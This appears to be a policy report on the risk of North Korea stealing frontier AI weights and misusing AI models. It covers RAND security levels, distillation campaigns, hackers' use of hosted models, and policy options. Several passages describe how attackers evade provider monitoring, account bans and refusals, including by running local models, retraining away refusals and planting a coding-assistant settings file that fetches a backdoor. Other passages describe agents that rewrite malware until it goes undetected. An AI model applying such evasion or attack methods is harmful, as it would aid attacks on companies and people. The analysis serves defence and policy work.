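North Korea probably has the money and the hackers to make a serious attempt to steal a leading AI company's weights. Security reviews that became public in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably stop such an attempt. But for most purposes North Korea would gain little, because free models are only a few months behind and it would struggle to run a very large stolen model.

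### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for judging weight security comes from RAND (2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 kinds of attack in nine groups. Some are ordinary break-ins through outdated software or stolen passwords, while others involve suppliers, bribed employees or physical access to a building. Most have already happened somewhere. A developer has to guard against all of them, because secure software won't stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights.

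RAND also sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Largest operation in that class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
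| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Security level 3 requires two independent layers of protection, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

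### Where North Korea fits

The classes describe operations, and one country can run operations in several classes. A state might send thousands of careless phishing emails one week and start a year-long effort against a single company the next. North Korea's best operations probably belong in class 4.

North Korea could afford the operation. RAND cites a 2015 BBC report of an allegation that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. That figure is old and uncertain, but even the lower end would pay for 40 operations at $10 million each. North Korean hackers also bring in money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than RAND's budget for a class 5 operation.

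Besides money, though, RAND's definition of class 5 includes a thousand specialists whose methods are years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades. There is little sign that North Korea has either. It may even lack some capabilities that class 4 assumes, such as the ability to intercept communications networks, because very little foreign internet traffic crosses its territory. It may be as good as the leading states at deceiving employees and getting in through suppliers, but much worse at other methods.

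RAND defined these classes in 2024, before AI models could do much hacking. A small team with a good model can now do work that used to take a larger team, so the headcounts probably overstate how many people an attacker needs.

### How well the leading laboratories protect their weights

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* quoted two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. The difference matters against a criminal gang, but less against a state, which level 3 is not meant to stop.

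Developers' public commitments are less specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders (roughly level 3), and that others have made no public commitment. A commitment doesn't show that the protection works.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI laboratories could improve their protection to level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with their own money. Level 5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. Three members of the team work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Some of the same people also worked on RAND's framework, so the estimates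 are not a second opinion on it.

If North Korea can mount class 4 operations and the reviews are right, it has a realistic chance of stealing weights from either company. It could also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). In practice, a failed attempt would probably alert the company and make the next one less likely to succeed.

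RAND describes leading models as taking up terabytes, and a copy that large is easier to notice or block than a few documents. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to get out. The limit would still leave room for about 300,000 tokens of ordinary answers a second, at four bytes per token. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

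### No confirmed theft so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have become public since. The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Miqu leak of 2024 began with people who already had permission to hold the files.

Several incidents have come uncomfortably close to weight theft. The same report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos, reportedly by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). They could use the model but did not have its weights. The difference matters because a company can cut off unauthorized users but cannot take back a stolen file.

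CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that this was security testing and that the team reached private code. A company would normally guard its weights more closely than its code. Still, the team was much smaller than the ten-person team that level 3 should withstand.

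The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Weight theft would be particularly easy to miss, because the company still has its own working copy after hackers copy a model. A cryptocurrency theft is easier to notice because the owner's balance drops and anyone can see the transfer on a public ledger.

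It is also possible that North Korea has never seriously tried to steal closed weights. Its hackers have plenty of other work, including cryptocurrency theft, which brings in money the state can spend. A hundred specialists who spent a year on one company's weights would have to give up a year of that work.

### What its thieves and IT workers are good at

The Bybit theft suggests how capable North Korean hackers are and how stealing weights would differ. The attackers got in through a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. AI companies also depend on outside suppliers, and RAND warns that one poorly protected copy of the weights can undo good security everywhere else. But the Bybit attackers only needed to get a fraudulent transfer approved, which required moving very little data. Someone stealing weights has to find the right machines and move terabytes without being noticed.

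North Korea could also try to reach closed weights by getting its IT workers hired at AI laboratories. Gekker and colleagues cite these workers as a reason for laboratories to vet their staff more thoroughly. Some of the workers use AI-generated pictures as well as stolen identities. Some also rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employers' laptops running so that the worker appears to be logging in from there.

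Barnhart observed that some of these workers have looked for jobs in AI, but there is no well-documented public case of one working for a leading developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The workers' main task is to earn wages, which they can do in any well-paid software job.

A worker who did get hired would probably still not have easy access to the weights. At level 3, staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company watches for unusual activity. Level 2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Some of the experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

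An insider might find it easier to take knowledge than weights. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 report, examines how developers can protect their techniques rather than their weights. It lists 44 kinds of attack, and the experts consulted for it worried most about people: employees who take bribes, job applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service, and staff who talk too much. A valuable technique can be explained in a short conversation, so limits on file transfers don't protect it.

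Stolen training techniques might suit North Korea better than stolen weights in one respect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training methods are fairly cheap to apply and could help a small team improve a model that anyone can download. A weights file does not contain these methods. Pretraining methods would be of little direct use without thousands of modern chips, although North Korea could try to sell the methods to someone who has the chips.

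### A lead of a few months

A state now has less to gain from stealing a closed model, because the best free models are closer behind. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had shrunk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months. Epoch AI's measurements since January 2026 put it at four months on average, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

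Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the gap with the United States. North Korea can benefit from that progress without stealing any weights.

North Korea would lose some of a stolen model's lead while getting it to work. If it copied a closed model the day it was released, it might need two months to rebuild the software and get the model running properly. If the best free model was four months behind, the stolen one would be ahead for only about two months after that. In hacking, it would be ahead for four or five. Stealing the model three months before its release would add three months to each figure.

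The gap on particular tasks can be larger than the average lag. In the British and American testers' simulated attack, for example, Kimi K3 got only about 60% as far as the leading American models. A model that is only a few months behind on average is of little use to an attacker if it can't complete the attack.

The stolen copy also stops improving, while free models keep getting better and cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Newer small models can often do what only a large one could do before, which matters particularly to a state with old chips. A year or two after the theft, a free model that fits on a gaming card might do many of the same jobs as the stolen one.

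### Could North Korea run it?

Developers seldom publish the size of their closed models. A 2-terabyte file at 16 bits per weight would hold a trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, those weights would take up 500 GB, about ten times the combined memory of the four Titan XP cards listed in the Kim Il Sung University paper.

North Korea could keep the weights in a large server's ordinary memory instead, as people already do with the biggest free models. But the server has to read every active weight for each new token. If its memory delivers 300 GB a second, the highest possible speed for one user is

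*tokens per second* = 300 GB ÷ *size of the active weights*.

The table applies this formula to three possible designs, each with 4-bit weights. An AI agent could plausibly write a million tokens during a long hacking job.

| Active weights per token | Data read per token | Highest speed | Time to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (as in Kimi K2) | 16 GB | 19 tokens a second | 15 hours |
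| 100 billion | 50 GB | 6 tokens a second | 46 hours |
| 300 billion | 150 GB | 2 tokens a second | 6 days |

One or two patient hackers could tolerate the first row. In the last row, the model would be nearly useless for an agent that has to react during a break-in, though it could still spend several days looking for flaws in a program's code.

The accuracy lost to quantisation could also erase some of the advantage that made the model worth stealing. Many users of free models have already worked out which compressed versions perform well, but a thief would have to test a stolen model alone.

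Money is again a minor problem. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model on suitable hardware cost less than $5 per million tokens. North Korea could afford to rent that hardware, but the provider might notice the stolen weights. Using smuggled data-centre chips would avoid this risk. If the reports of orders for top-end chips are right and the smugglers can deliver at least eight, the model's size becomes a much smaller obstacle.

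### When theft would be worth the trouble

The best target would be a model that excels at hacking and that the developer has not released or offers only to approved customers. Hacking earns North Korea a lot of money, free models lag furthest behind at it, and a few people could use the stolen model even if it ran slowly. As a rough calculation, if the model raised the chance of another $1.5 billion theft by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $15 million, which is more than the $10 million budget of a class 4 operation.

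The calculation assumes that the theft of the weights succeeds. If the chance of success is only one in five, the expected gain falls to $3 million, and the model would have to raise the chance of a big cryptocurrency theft by more than three percentage points to justify the cost. The developer can also give the same model to software companies so that they find and fix weaknesses first, which would shorten the time in which a thief could profit from it.

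North Korea could also steal a model to sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief who can't use a stolen technique might sell it to a richer buyer, and the same reasoning applies to weights. A state with large data centres could run the model at full speed and study it for clues to how the developer built it. That state might pay in chips, which North Korea needs more than it needs another large model.

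However, North Korea could have difficulty finding a buyer for stolen weights. China is the obvious candidate, but it has far more hackers and can attempt the theft itself. Russia has closer official ties with North Korea in AI, but it depends on imports for advanced chips. Any buyer would also have to consider that the files might be fake or contain a backdoor, and that North Korea could sell the same files to others. The price would fall as free models improved. There is no public evidence that North Korea has sold or shared a stolen model.

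Gekker and colleagues want the United States to plan how it would respond to weight theft, with sanctions among the options. North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that the threat of more would probably do little to deter it. A buyer in China or Russia might have more to lose.

### Distillation as the cheaper route

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, reproduces some of a closed model's abilities without a break-in. RAND includes it in a list of 38 kinds of attack, even though the weights never leave the developer. It requires only a customer's access to the model, and much of the recent dispute between the United States and China concerns companies that allegedly got this access by deception.

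American accusations grew during 2026. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. In a White House memo in April, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns and wrote that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

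The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. According to CyberScoop, the advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The same month, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of using fake accounts, proxy networks and other users' conversations to copy Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

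Particle News' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy US AI Models* reports that the Chinese embassy called the allegations baseless. American developers have a commercial interest in saying that their rivals copied them. But they can see their own account records, so they probably have better evidence that the campaigns took place than of how much the copying helped. Chinese developers have published substantial technical work, and distillation alone does not explain their models.

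North Korea could do the same on a small scale. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, collecting 52,000 examples, the number used for Alpaca, would take fewer than 80 accounts. North Korean IT workers already create false accounts as part of their work, so they could easily do this. But the developer could notice the pattern and close the accounts. In experiments on ChatGPT imitations, such training also copied style much better than ability.

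North Korea may get more from distilling a free model. A team could run a large Chinese model slowly on one server, collect its answers for several weeks, and use them to train a small model that runs on ordinary gaming cards. Nobody outside could see the requests or cut off access. If the American allegations are right, the Chinese models already contain some of what their developers copied from Claude and ChatGPT, and North Korea would get that with the download.

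## What a retrained model would change for misuse and national security

North Korean hackers and IT workers already use AI routinely, and much of it runs on American companies' computers. Running a model on their own machines would let them avoid those companies' monitoring and account bans. For most kinds of misuse, though, an unmodified free model would do that just as well, and retraining it would add little.

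### What North Koreans do with hosted models

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Kimsuky had used language models to find experts on North Korean defence and nuclear policy and to write phishing messages, according to NK News. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) dates North Korean IT workers' use of AI to 2024 as well. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how they used a face-swapping application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Once hired, they had chatbots answer their colleagues' emails.

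Anthropic (2025) gives the most detailed account of these workers, based on Claude accounts it later banned. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, other programming 29% and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of their use looked like the work of someone who already had a job.

Hackers have used the same services for theft. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that two North Korean groups used Google's Gemini in campaigns to steal cryptocurrency and to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose users had asked for help with malware, password theft and phishing emails, many of them about cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the activity fits what is known of North Korean hackers, but that the company could not confirm who was behind it.

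By October 2026, nearly every North Korean group that Microsoft follows was using AI heavily. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranks the most active groups on a four-stage scale, which IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises. Three groups are at the top stage, using AI in every part of their work, and four are one stage below. One of those four, Onyx Sleet, made more than 100 phishing documents in August and September, sometimes dozens within minutes.

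Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, ranks lowest of the eight, but its server held software for running local models. Microsoft may see less of Kimsuky's AI work because the group does some of it on its own machines.

In November 2026, Google described a suspected North Korean group that used AI without needing an account. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that the group altered a settings file in its victims' software projects so that the victims' own copies of the coding assistant Claude Code fetched a backdoor. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) also reports that the targets were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

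### Faster work or new abilities?

The companies mostly say that AI speeds up North Koreans' work. Microsoft calls it a "force multiplier" and finds that people still choose the targets and decide when to attack. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the Korean-language accounts abilities beyond what was already publicly available.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the IT workers, who seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. Anthropic illustrates this with simulated prompts, such as a question about how to use Outlook. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. If people with much less training can now hold the same jobs, the state can send more workers.

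The workers' requests to Claude are weaker evidence of what they could have done alone than Anthropic suggests, because many good programmers also let Claude write their routine code. Frequent questions about the basics would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's published examples are simulated, and it does not say how many of the workers asked such questions.

Hacking may be another case of new ability. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) judges that managing so many exploits without AI would be impractical. A skilled person could do each step, but no group has enough skilled people to do it thousands of times.

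More speed can also make an attack more likely to succeed, even if the attackers are no better at deceiving people. For example, if one recipient in 2,000 falls for a phishing message, a group that sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of at least one success, and a group that sends 10,000 has a 99% chance.

All these reports are limited to what a company can see on its own service and, if it also sells security software, on its customers' machines. A hacker who used Claude for emails and a local model for malware would look to Anthropic like someone who only wrote emails. The companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI's finding of no new abilities is convenient for OpenAI, while Anthropic's more alarming account supports its case for strict safeguards.

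### What changes when the model runs on the state's own machines

A company that hosts a model has several ways to stop misuse, and most of them disappear as soon as someone downloads the weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted closed model | Free model on the state's own machine | The same free model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes | Yes, though some models rarely refuse | Mostly gone |
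| Logs that the company can search | Yes | No | No |
| Account bans | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | No | No |

Retraining changes only the first row. A state that mainly wants privacy can download a free model and use it unmodified. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter* reports that Kimsuky used local tools to evade monitoring. In *The Offline Turn*, cyberwarrior76 argues that the group is moving its AI work in-house for that reason. But cyberwarrior76 also notes that the evidence comes only from Genians, and the operators of that server were still pasting questions into ChatGPT.

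The biggest loss for defenders would probably be the logs. Anthropic learned from its logs what the IT workers asked for, and Google noticed APT45's thousands of prompts in its own. Companies also share what they find, such as the internet addresses and email accounts behind an operation, so one company's logs can help others find the same people. Google acknowledges that it cannot directly prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools, although it monitors the criminal market for them.

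Account bans have a limited effect. Anthropic's automated checks caught one North Korean malware group while it was setting up its accounts, before it had sent any prompts, and Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent IT workers. But Google describes services that automatically register new accounts as old ones close. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for about three weeks. North Korea can therefore often get back in, though doing so takes time and risks exposing it again.

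If North Korea moved to local models, defenders would lose some visibility but could still examine the phishing messages and malware that reached their targets. Microsoft inferred that Onyx Sleet had used AI from the creation times recorded in Onyx Sleet's files, and it found emojis and chatty comments in another group's malware that looked like a chatbot's work. Neither clue depends on the company that made the model. But these clues show only that someone used AI, not what else the group was planning.

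Moving to local models also has drawbacks for the hackers. They would give up the best closed models for ones that are six to seven months behind at hacking and must run on old or smuggled chips. A sensible group would probably use both, with a hosted model for work that looks innocent and a local one for the rest.

### Phishing and fraud

Free models can already write fluent emails, tailor a CV to a job advertisement and produce routine website code. Personalising a message requires facts about the recipient, which a hacker can put in the prompt or supply through RAG. Fine-tuning would teach the model a style it mostly has already.

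Retraining on North Korean text could backfire. The Kimsuky operators gave themselves away partly through their North Korean spellings. A model that writes South Korean by default hides that clue, but one tuned on a ministry's own letters might reintroduce it.

A phishing unit could improve a model by training it on messages that got replies. It would need many such messages, and it would have to separate the effect of the wording from the effects of topic, timing and recipient. Since messages cost almost nothing to send, sending more of them would usually be easier than retraining the model.

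The IT workers have even less reason to retrain a model. Most of their prompts were about ordinary programming, a skill that every developer of a general model already works hard to improve. A hosted coding assistant is also their safest choice, because their employers expect programmers to use one.

### Cyber operations

In 2026, AI has changed most in hacking, mostly because of better general models and the software around them. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, and finds that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

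A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In a separate criminal case, attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

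Anthropic's account covers its most notable cases and does not compare the same attackers with and without AI. The hackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Based on the lag Epoch AI measured, the best free models of December 2026 should hack about as well as the best closed ones did in May or June. They may therefore be good enough for such operations without retraining.

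The British and American test of Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion. The unmodified model completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If that rate held and each attempt were independent, a group that tried ten companies would have a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Real companies have staff who may notice the intrusion and respond, so the true figure could be much lower. Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise rate.

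North Korean groups can download the supporting software too. IntelFusions reports that two of them have been using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents test networks for weaknesses, since late October 2026. Microsoft takes their quick uptake as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear, but finds that people direct the operations.

Attackers have also found a substitute for fine-tuning. Google saw some of them try a plug-in for a coding assistant that contains condensed lessons from more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese website collected between 2010 and 2016. The model consults these lessons while it examines a program, much as in RAG, and its weights stay the same. A hacking unit could add its own records the same way and correct an entry in minutes, without retraining the model.

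Fine-tuning would still help with models that refuse requests. It might also teach a small model that runs quickly on a gaming graphics card to do one repetitive job well, such as sorting network scan results. A large gain in overall hacking skill seems unlikely, since training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles barely improved the model in OpenAI's experiment.

In November, Google reported finding a framework on an exposed server that combined local models with more advanced ones and was configured to look for flaws, write exploits and launch them without human involvement. Google had not seen such a system before, and it may be a sign of where this is heading. Google did not attribute the framework to North Korea and could confirm only how it was configured, not that it had attacked anyone. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits, which target flaws not yet known to the software's maker, in August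 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but one month's count cannot establish that.

### Surveillance and propaganda

Fine-tuning would probably help North Korea most in surveillance of its own population. Sorting messages by topic or tone is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers, like the headline sorting that Ko-LLaMA learned from labelled examples. Censors produce such labels as part of their work. A small tuned model can also process far more text per chip than a large one, which matters when the input is everything people write on a domestic network.

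A hosted service would be a poor fit for surveillance because the state would have to send its citizens' messages to a foreign company, which might then close the account. In its September report, Anthropic lists systems built to identify and monitor dissidents among the operations it shut down.

Such a system would make many mistakes. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are of the kind the police want, and that the model catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 of the messages the police want and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the flagged messages would be innocent. A government that cared little about false accusations might still find this useful, because its officers would have about 10,000 messages to read instead of a million. Most of the harm would fall on North Koreans and would be nearly invisible from outside the country.

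Spying on foreigners requires less training. Whisper, which Genians found on the Kimsuky server, can transcribe recordings, and an ordinary free model can translate and summarise the text.

Google found in May 2026 that state-backed groups were using Gemini to research, write and translate propaganda, but that this had produced no "breakthrough capabilities". Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. The main constraint is more likely to be reaching an audience that trusts the source. The CopyCop network in Russia produced as many articles as it wanted using uncensored models made by others, but few of them attracted attention. North Korea could copy that approach for its propaganda abroad without training a model.

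A ministry might well tune a model to reproduce the distinctive style of the state's domestic propaganda. This would save its writers some time but would hardly change what people read or hear, since the state already controls newspapers and broadcasts.

### Weapons research

Most tests of AI and weapons measure whether a model could help a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That result is important for assessing terrorism, but it is much less informative about a state with weapons programmes, laboratories and trained staff.

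North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, before useful chatbots existed. Its weapons scientists would judge a model against their own knowledge, their archives and whatever they can obtain from abroad. Access to materials and testing also limits such programmes, and a language model provides neither. A model could still save time on translating foreign papers, writing and debugging simulation code and searching old reports, but an unmodified model with RAG can do all of this. RAG would also be more reliable than fine-tuning for drawing on secret archives, because an engineer can check the original document.

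Biology may be an exception because developers have begun to remove some biological material from pretraining data, so an outsider would have to retrain the model to restore that knowledge. Retraining helped gpt-oss more with biology than with hacking, but OpenAI measured its answers to questions, not success in a laboratory. It is uncertain how much a current model would help a state's biologists, and a government that tested this would be unlikely to publish the results.

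### What export law covers

American export law treats closed weights differently from published ones. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued its first export rule aimed at model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send many foreign countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, roughly 300 million times the computation in the ministry's small training run. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling those would have achieved little.

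The rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Sending closed weights to North Korea still requires a licence under a separate American embargo, which covers nearly every export to the country. The withdrawal mainly removed the control on transfers to other countries, from which a copy might have leaked.

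American export regulations generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain without restrictions, so a developer does not need a licence to publish a model's weights online, even though North Koreans can download them. Sanctions still apply to people, so an American who helped a North Korean ministry install and tune a freely available model could be breaking the law.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers much more aggressively than before, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A government can exert this much control over a hosted model because one company can switch it off for everybody. An order to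 withdraw an open-weight model would stop new downloads from the developer's site but would not affect the copies people already had.

Rules on protecting weights from theft are looser. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. A law could require a particular RAND security level for the most capable models. But Gekker and colleagues expect level 4 to take two to three years, so a law requiring it would have to delay some models or give companies time to reach it.

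### Four policy positions

People who want to **secure closed weights first** point out that theft is irreversible and that preventing it has almost no effect on ordinary users. The most dangerous models, such as those that are best at hacking, are often ones that developers have not released. If a thief can copy them, decisions about who may use them become pointless. This is the least controversial position, and it protects the models that North Korea cannot get by other means. But better security costs money, slows down research staff, and does nothing about models that anyone can download for free.

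The best argument for restricting the strongest open weights is also that a release can't be reversed. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter the next day, while the developer of an open model can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders can remove refusals cheaply, so anyone deciding whether to release a model has to assume that they will. Even a delay of a few months could help, because software companies could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it.

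The main objection is that restrictions in one country would not be enough. The top free model for hacking is Chinese, and a North Korean group that lost access to the next Llama or gpt-oss would download the next GLM or Kimi. Restrictions that included China would be much more effective but far harder to agree on, since Chinese companies gain customers and influence by giving their models away.

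Defenders of open release want to keep weights open and strengthen defences. They ask how much a model adds to what attackers already have. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in July 2024 and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, though it wanted the government to keep watching for risks. Hospitals, universities and small countries benefit from models they can run privately and adapt to their own languages. Outside researchers also need weights to study how models fail, and many of the safety experiments on fine-tuning would have been impossible without them. If American companies stopped publishing weights, their users would mostly turn to Chinese models.

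Stronger defences also work against every attacker, whichever model they use. Microsoft advises employers to call a job applicant's references, check whether other accounts share the applicant's phone number, and be suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera in several interviews. Better face-swapping will weaken the camera check. A more serious problem is that an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to update its software. Anthropic argues that the Russian group's self-repairing malware has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who now have to find new ways to detect it each time. The 2024 assessment also predates the free models that can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network.

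Governments would do better to control chips than model files, because files are easy to copy and hard to track, while advanced chips come from a few factories and must be physically shipped. Chip controls also work against both stolen and free models, since both need hardware. They can prevent large-scale post-training and keep a very large model from serving many users at once.

Chip controls on North Korea have already achieved much of what they can. The hardware listed in its academic papers is mostly old, and there is no sign that its universities are training large models. But fine-tuning a small model with LoRA takes only one gaming card, which a smuggler can carry in a bag. INSS's case for rethinking chip sanctions is a better argument for adding other measures than for dropping the sanctions, since with thousands of data-centre chips, North Korea could do far more than build an exhibition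 chatbot.

### Which measures could affect North Korea

| Measure | What it could deny North Korea | What it would not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security at AI companies | The newest closed models | Free downloads |
| Export licences for closed weights | Copies held in countries with weak security | Theft from the developer, and free downloads |
| Licence terms that ban military use | Almost nothing | Any user beyond the reach of Western courts |
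| American limits on open releases | Some future Western models | Chinese models and existing copies |
| Limits that include China | The strongest future free models | Existing copies |
| Chip controls | Large training runs and fast service for many users | Small fine-tuning runs |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Rented data-centre chips | Work on its own hardware |
| Account bans by AI companies | Steady access to the best hosted models | Local models |
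| Better defences at likely targets | Some of the money and secrets that it steals | Surveillance at home and weapons research |

No measure in the table would stop North Korea from altering a small free model, because it could already have the files and needs only ordinary hardware. Identity checks are relatively cheap and would close one of its easier routes to better chips, but its IT workers are practised at passing them with borrowed identities. A cloud company would have a better chance of catching them if it also checked who pays, where the customer logs in from and whether several accounts share the same details.

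Defences at cryptocurrency companies may do the most good for the money. These companies are among North Korea's main targets, and what it steals from them helps to pay for its other programmes. Requiring two people to check the destination of every large transfer and confirm it on separate devices makes theft harder, whether the attacker used Claude, an unmodified Chinese model or no AI.
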